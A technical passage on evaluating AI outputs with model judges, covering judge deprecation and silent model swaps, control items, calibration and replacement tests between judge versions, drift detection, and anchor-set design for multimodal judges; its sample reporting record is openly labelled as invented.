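LLaVA-Bench's judge has changed too. The original 2023 version used a text-only GPT-4, but *Look Before You Commit* (2026) used GPT-4o. The benchmark's name stayed the same, so a table that copies scores from several papers can mix judges without anyone noticing.

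Software can also switch models without notifying the researcher. Make, a service for building automated workflows, sends requests for several retired GPT-4 models to GPT-4.1. According to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, the workflows keep running and may still display the old model's name. A researcher who had set up MMHal-Bench grading in Make could see "gpt-4-0314" while GPT-4.1 assigned the scores.

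A benchmark's maintainers can limit the effect of a judge model's withdrawal by publishing every candidate answer along with the judge's raw output. A later judge can then regrade the old answers, even if the models that produced them have also been withdrawn.

### Control items

Researchers can check a hosted judge for unannounced changes by having it grade the same few items at regular intervals. Sunkavalli did this with 12 essays that were not part of the main study. Each of the 12 judges graded them at temperature 0 at the start of the study, at the boundary between days, and at the end. Sunkavalli planned to stop and discard the affected data if a judge's scores shifted.

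Between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 as a "legacy" model. The restriction came to light when all 12 requests failed at the next check with the control essays. Sunkavalli kept the completed Portuguese scores and continued with 11 judges, without adding a substitute.

A refusal is easy to notice, as Sunkavalli points out, and control items are for the harder case of a judge that keeps answering but grades differently. No such case came up in the study. The controls were also incomplete, because Sonnet 4 finished only one round of control essays, less than three minutes before its last Portuguese essay. That round shows how the judge was behaving at the end but can't rule out an earlier change.

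The number of control items should depend on the smallest shift that matters. Suppose the researcher compares the average score before and after. If δ is the shift and s is the standard deviation of the differences for individual items, then an 80% chance of detecting it requires about:

items = (2.8 × s / δ)²

For a shift of 19 points and an s of 47, this gives (2.8 × 47 / 19)², or 48 items. In Sunkavalli's simulations with real version changes, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, almost every time took about 100 essays. Tracking agreement with human scores worked less well, and with 20 essays it detected even the largest shift, 133 points, only 77% of the time.

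Averages can fail to show a change in ranking, and they barely showed one in the upgrade from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Researchers should therefore also look at individual items and compare the changes with those between two runs on the same day.

Control items for a multimodal judge should also test its vision. They might cover small lettering, counts, positions and colours, each with a true and a false description. If the judge starts accepting false readings of small signs but grades everything else as before, the provider may have changed how it resizes images. Some items should be hard to judge, because a judge may still get the easy ones right after a considerable change.

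### Open weights or a stronger closed judge

The strongest closed judges can be much more accurate than open-weight ones. On the reasoning pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B was 23 points behind Gemini 3 Pro and wrong more than 40% of the time, so its verdicts are of little use even though anyone can reproduce them.

The gap is sometimes smaller, and the judging procedure can matter more than the model. On Zou and colleagues' version of MLLM-as-a-Judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.6% without BIRCH, the method in which the judge first corrects both answers, and 73.4% with it. Llama 3.2 90B, an older, open-weight model, scored 75.1% with BIRCH.

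Open weights also let other researchers study a judge's errors. They can rerun any verdict with a different image or prompt, and read the probabilities that many providers hide. However, they need hardware that can run a large model, and they have to document the software around it.

For decisions within a single project, such as choosing between two training runs this month, the most accurate judge is usually the best choice, even if it will be retired next year. A public benchmark that should last for years has a stronger reason to use an open-weight judge, provided the judge agrees well enough with people on that benchmark's own items. If only a closed judge is good enough, the maintainers can have an open-weight one grade the same answers from the start, so that they know how the two differ before the closed judge is retired.

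### A completed record

Yang and colleagues propose a short checklist for reports that use a judge. It includes the number of valid and readable items, the treatment of ties, the parser's success rate and its rule for failures. It also includes tests with the answers reversed and padded, the correlation between repeated votes, the raw outputs and paired significance tests. They wrote it for text judges, so it doesn't cover images. It also has no entry for the judge's exact version.

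The record below fills these gaps. It supports the claim that model B hallucinates less than model A. The judge is a real open-weight model, but models A and B and all the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On everyday photos, fewer of B's descriptions than A's contain a visual hallucination |
| Candidate answers | One description per photo from A (snapshot of 1 September 2026) and B (15 October 2026), same prompt |
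| Photos | 500, a random sample from a public collection |
| Judge | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, 16-bit weights, with a hash for every file |
| Software and dates | vLLM 0.11.0 on the researchers' own GPUs, 2–3 November 2026 |
| Images | JPEG files, longest side 1,536 pixels, no further resizing |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 800 tokens of output, no separate reasoning mode |
| Prompt | The judge sees the photo and one description, lists any unsupported claims, then writes "yes" (hallucination) or "no"; full text in the appendix |
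| Parser | Reads the last line; one retry; no default verdict |
| Readable verdicts | 988 of 1,000 at first, 9 more after a retry, 3 never |
| Valid photos | 497 with a readable verdict for both models |
| Ties | Both descriptions hallucinated on 89 photos, neither on 273 |
| Order and padding | Order doesn't apply to single answers; a neutral extra sentence changed 3 of 100 verdicts |
| Use of the image | With the wrong photo, "yes" verdicts rose from 32 to 97 out of 100 |
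| Repeats | One vote per description; a second run changed 2 of 100 verdicts |
| Control items | 40, before and after the run; no verdict changed |
| Length and coverage | A: 92 words, 80% of the main objects; B: 88 words, 79% |
| Human check, A | People found hallucinations in 40 of 100 descriptions; the judge caught 31 and wrongly flagged 4 others |
| Human check, B | People found hallucinations in 33 of 100; the judge caught 25 and wrongly flagged 4 others |
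| Result | A: 174 of 497 (35.0%); B: 139 of 497 (28.0%) |
| Paired test | Only A hallucinated on 85 photos, only B on 50; exact McNemar test, p = 0.003; difference 7.0 points (95% interval 2.5 to 11.6) |
| Number of comparisons | One, planned in advance |
| Public files | Photos, descriptions, raw judge outputs, human labels and code |

With a closed judge, the researchers would report the full snapshot name, the platform and any announced shutdown date instead of the hashes. The control items would also matter more, because outsiders can't check which files the company runs.

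The record lets a reader rule out several other explanations for the result. The two models' descriptions have almost the same length and coverage, so B didn't hallucinate less by describing much less. The three unreadable verdicts are too few to change the outcome. The judge's responses also changed clearly when it was given the wrong photo.

The human check is the weakest part because it is too small to rule out that the judge's uneven detection explains the whole result. The judge caught 78% of A's hallucinations and 76% of B's, but these rates come from only 40 and 33 descriptions, so the difference between them is uncertain by about 20 points either way. The true rates could be 78% and 60%, for example. If both models hallucinated in 40% of their descriptions and the judge raised no false alarms, A would then score 31% and B 24%, a 7-point gap caused entirely by the judge. Labelling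 400 descriptions from each model instead of 100 would roughly halve the uncertainty.

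## Replacing a judge that is retired or upgraded

A benchmark's maintainers should compare an old judge with its replacement while both still run. The work has four steps:

1. Keep the old candidate answers, with their images, prompts and raw verdicts.
2. Have both judges score an anchor set, a small fixed set of items, at least twice each. The repeats show how often each judge disagrees with itself.
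3. Work out from the scores whether the new judge has moved the scale, changed the order of the answers or stopped distinguishing between them.
4. Convert the old scores, regrade the old answers or reject the new judge, depending on the result.

If the old judge is no longer available, researchers can still compare the new judge's scores with the old judge's saved scores. But they can't measure the old judge's test-retest agreement unless it graded some items twice.

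### The compatibility test

Zhang and Yang propose a test for steps 2 to 4. Their anchor set has 48 research proposals: 12 sound ones, 12 with known defects and 24 ordinary ones. The researcher asks three questions in order and stops at the first "yes".

| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped distinguishing between items? | More than half of its scores are the same value, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
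| Has the order changed? | Rank agreement between the judges is below both judges' test-retest level | Regrade with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has only the origin moved? | The judges disagree about more than 10% of items at the cut-off | Calibrate the old scores |

Separation is the gap between the average scores of the sound and the defective anchors, divided by the spread of scores within each group. It is unreliable when a judge gives nearly everything the same score, because the spread is then close to zero. The new version of Mistral had this problem. Its separation was 0.24, but when Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, it fell below 0.30 only 51% of the time. A much clearer sign of the problem was that the judge gave about 90% of the anchors the same score.

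About 24 anchors can be enough if they include both good and bad items. For the Qwen and Gemma upgrades, balanced subsets of 16 to 24 gave the same diagnosis as the full set at least 94% of the time. Random selection worked badly, and with eight random anchors, 62% of draws had too few sound or defective proposals to calculate a separation.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds by convention, after seeing much of their data. They then tried two of them, the separation limit and the 10% limit, on judges they had not used to set the thresholds.

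### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

One of these trials compared OpenAI's snapshots of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with a score of 6 as the cut-off for accepting a proposal. Zhang and Yang ran the anchors, then checked the diagnosis on 220 other proposals. Rank agreement in the table is Kendall's τ.

| Measure | 48 anchors | 220 other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards strictness | 0.45 SD | 0.73 SD |
| Disagreement at the cut-off | 12.5% | 32.7% |
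| τ between the versions | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| τ, GPT-5.4 with itself | 0.89 | not measured |
| τ, GPT-5.5 with itself | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Separation on the anchors was 3.52 for the old version and 3.11 for the new one, so GPT-5.5 could still distinguish sound proposals from defective ones. Disagreement at the cut-off was above 10%, so the rule required calibration. Zhang and Yang fitted a conversion to the anchors and applied it to the 220 proposals, which reduced disagreement from 33% to 19%. About 30 fewer proposals fell on the wrong side of the cut-off, but about 42 still did.

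The anchors considerably understated the change. Six disagreements out of 48 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 6% to 25%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 33%. Half the anchors are clearly sound or clearly defective, which probably left fewer of them near the cut-off. But for Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift (0.30 SD, compared with 0.11 on the other proposals). An anchor set like this one therefore shows the kind of change better than its size.

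The trial also skipped the second question, which would have led to a different action. Rank agreement between the GPT versions was below both test-retest levels on the anchors, so by the published rule the researcher should regrade. The same applies to the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral upgrades, so none of the four would have reached the calibration step. A difference of 0.04 on 48 anchors could easily be noise, and the rule would work better if it required a gap larger than chance would produce. But on the 220 proposals, the gap was wide (0.66 against 0.82). A developer who only needs pass or fail decisions might accept calibrated GPT-5.4 scores, but one who publishes a ranking should regrade.

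Regrading matters even more when the replacement comes from another company. Zhang and Yang compared all twelve cross-family pairs among their six open-weight judges. The median rank agreement was 0.30, and switching judges replaced 40% to 77% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%. The three upgrades within a family replaced 34% to 52%.

### Why calibration can restore a mean but not an order

Calibration normally uses a monotone mapping, in which a higher old score never becomes a lower new one. Isotonic regression, the method Zhang and Yang used for the GPT pair, finds the monotone mapping that fits the anchors with the smallest squared error. Suppose both judges have scored four captions:

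| Caption | Old judge | New judge | Old score after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 5.5 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

After calibration, the mean of the old judge's scores matches the new judge's exactly. But the new judge ranks B above C, reversing the old judge's order. No monotone mapping of the old scores can place C below B, so the best fit is a tie.

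Zhang and Yang prove the general case for a judge that adds up weighted criteria. If the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, a monotone mapping converts the old scores into the new ones exactly. If the weights' proportions have changed and the answers are varied enough, every monotone mapping misorders at least one pair of answers. In the GPT case, calibration did not change which answers were in the old judge's top 30%, so that selection still overlapped with GPT-5.5's by only 72.7%.

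A developer who can't regrade every proposal can regrade some of them. For Qwen, combining 80 to 150 calls to the new judge with statistical estimates for the remaining proposals reproduced the new judge's top 30% with an F1 of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the old scores alone.

Calibration can also make scores worse. Gemma 3 scored every anchor between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range to show how scores outside it should change. A straight line fitted to 24 of these anchors had a slope of 2.5. When Zhang and Yang applied it to other proposals, the average gap between the versions grew from 0.06 to 0.74 SD.

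### Calibrating against human scores

Converting old scores to a new judge's scale keeps a series of results continuous, but both judges could still be far from human opinion. Sunkavalli instead calibrated the essay judges against human scores. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the root-mean-square error of an uncalibrated judge was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average offset reduced it to 167 points with 10 human-scored anchors and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line to 100 anchors reduced it to 154.

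Ten essays provided most of the improvement. The remaining error was mainly disagreement about individual essays, which an offset can't correct and which matters when there is a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, the judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, going by the human scores. Calibration with 100 anchors reduced this to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

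Calibration worked much better for group averages. It removed almost all of the false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and 95% of calibrations were within 13 points of the truth.

Sunkavalli's check with 20 repeated essays can show when a judge needs recalibrating. In a single comparison, it raised a false alarm only 4% to 6% of the time, but running such a test after every new item causes false alarms to accumulate.

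### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

When a company continuously grades its chatbot's answers, the scores may fall because the chatbot got worse or because the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes by having the judge regrade human-labelled answers, called anchors, in between the new ones. The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

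To detect such a change, Li uses a running bet that starts with a stake of 1. After each anchor, the bet that the judge has become stricter is multiplied by:

e = 1 + λ(q − g)

Here g is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q is the average of g before monitoring began. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier anchors. A second bet, with the sign reversed, tests for leniency. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q and the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five criteria with two bets each make ten bets, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often someone checks.

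In simulations with 200 anchors, the judge regraded one anchor for every five new items. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the bets detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection was slow, typically coming about 500 items after the change. With 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 items, the bets detected the change in only 4 of the 60 chatbot runs. A common alternative, repeating a significance test on recent anchors after each regrade, raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot runs in which nothing had changed.

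A stricter judge can also set off the chatbot alarm. Li's rule is to attribute the drop to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the chatbot alarm or within a set number of items after it. With a window of 300 items, the rule correctly identified a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 chatbot runs and all 120 summary runs. Half of these runs also contained a real decline in quality, which the rule also attributes to the judge, so the company has to check the chatbot again after recalibrating.

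### When the judge stays the same and the answers change

A judge with open weights can be kept indefinitely, but *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a fixed judge can lose agreement with people because the cases it grades have changed. The paper finds that repeatedly revising the judge's instructions can restore performance.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges trained on older models' answers assess newer models' answers. They fine-tuned three models in three ways each, using pairs of maths solutions from models such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2. All nine judges were less accurate on solutions from stronger and mostly newer models, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Training on these solutions instead improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points.

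Eight of the nine judges trained on newer models' solutions graded those better than the older ones, so even if newer models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot, that can't be the whole explanation. These judges still graded the older solutions about as well as the original judges did, and some did better. A retrained judge can therefore usually regrade a benchmark's old answers too.

The declines were smaller on MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions depend more on knowledge, so a judge may become outdated faster on reasoning. All the judges were text models with at most 24 billion parameters, and the results don't show how quickly a large general model with instructions would become outdated.

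Two judges can agree on an anchor set made up only of old answers and still both fail on new ones. Maintainers should keep a fixed core of anchors for comparisons over time and add freshly labelled answers from current models before replacing a judge. Li also recommends relabelling anchors when the grading standard changes.

### An anchor set for images

All the replacement studies above used text judges. What an image anchor set should contain is therefore inferred from those studies and from the known weaknesses of multimodal judges, and the inference still needs testing.

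Hallucination and reasoning items should have separate results. If a new judge became one point stricter on descriptions and one point more lenient on solutions, the average over a pooled set with equal numbers of each would not change. Li found a similar problem when monitoring the chatbot. In every run, the monitor missed a mild decline confined to one topic when all topics were pooled, but it could detect the decline when it tracked topics separately.

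| Set | Good items | Bad items |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Accurate descriptions, some short and some detailed; refusals where the image can't answer the question | Copies with one false object, colour, count, position or sign text; descriptions of a different image; needless refusals |
| Reasoning | Correct solutions with sound steps | Misread diagrams with correct calculations; correct readings with a faulty step; correct answers from unsound reasoning; wrong answers with plausible explanations |

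The set should include descriptions paired with the wrong image, because Lee and colleagues found that many judges barely mark them down. Each set also needs ordinary answers from the models the judge will grade, covering the whole range of scores, to avoid the problem that ruined Gemma's calibration.

If each of the two sets copied Zhang and Yang's mix of 12 good, 12 bad and 24 ordinary items, people would have to label 96 items. Scoring each item three times with each judge would take 576 calls. Twelve bad items would include only two or three of each kind of error, so a maintainer who suspects that the new judge can't read signs, for example, should add a few dozen items on signs alone.

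For a judge that compares two answers, the anchors should be preference pairs, shown in both orders. Even fairly strong judges can be sensitive to order. Yang and colleagues found that reversing it changed 14.7% of MiniMax M2.7's verdicts. Because a pairwise judge gives no scores to convert, the maintainers have to regrade the old pairs if the old and new judges disagree with each other more often than each disagrees with itself.
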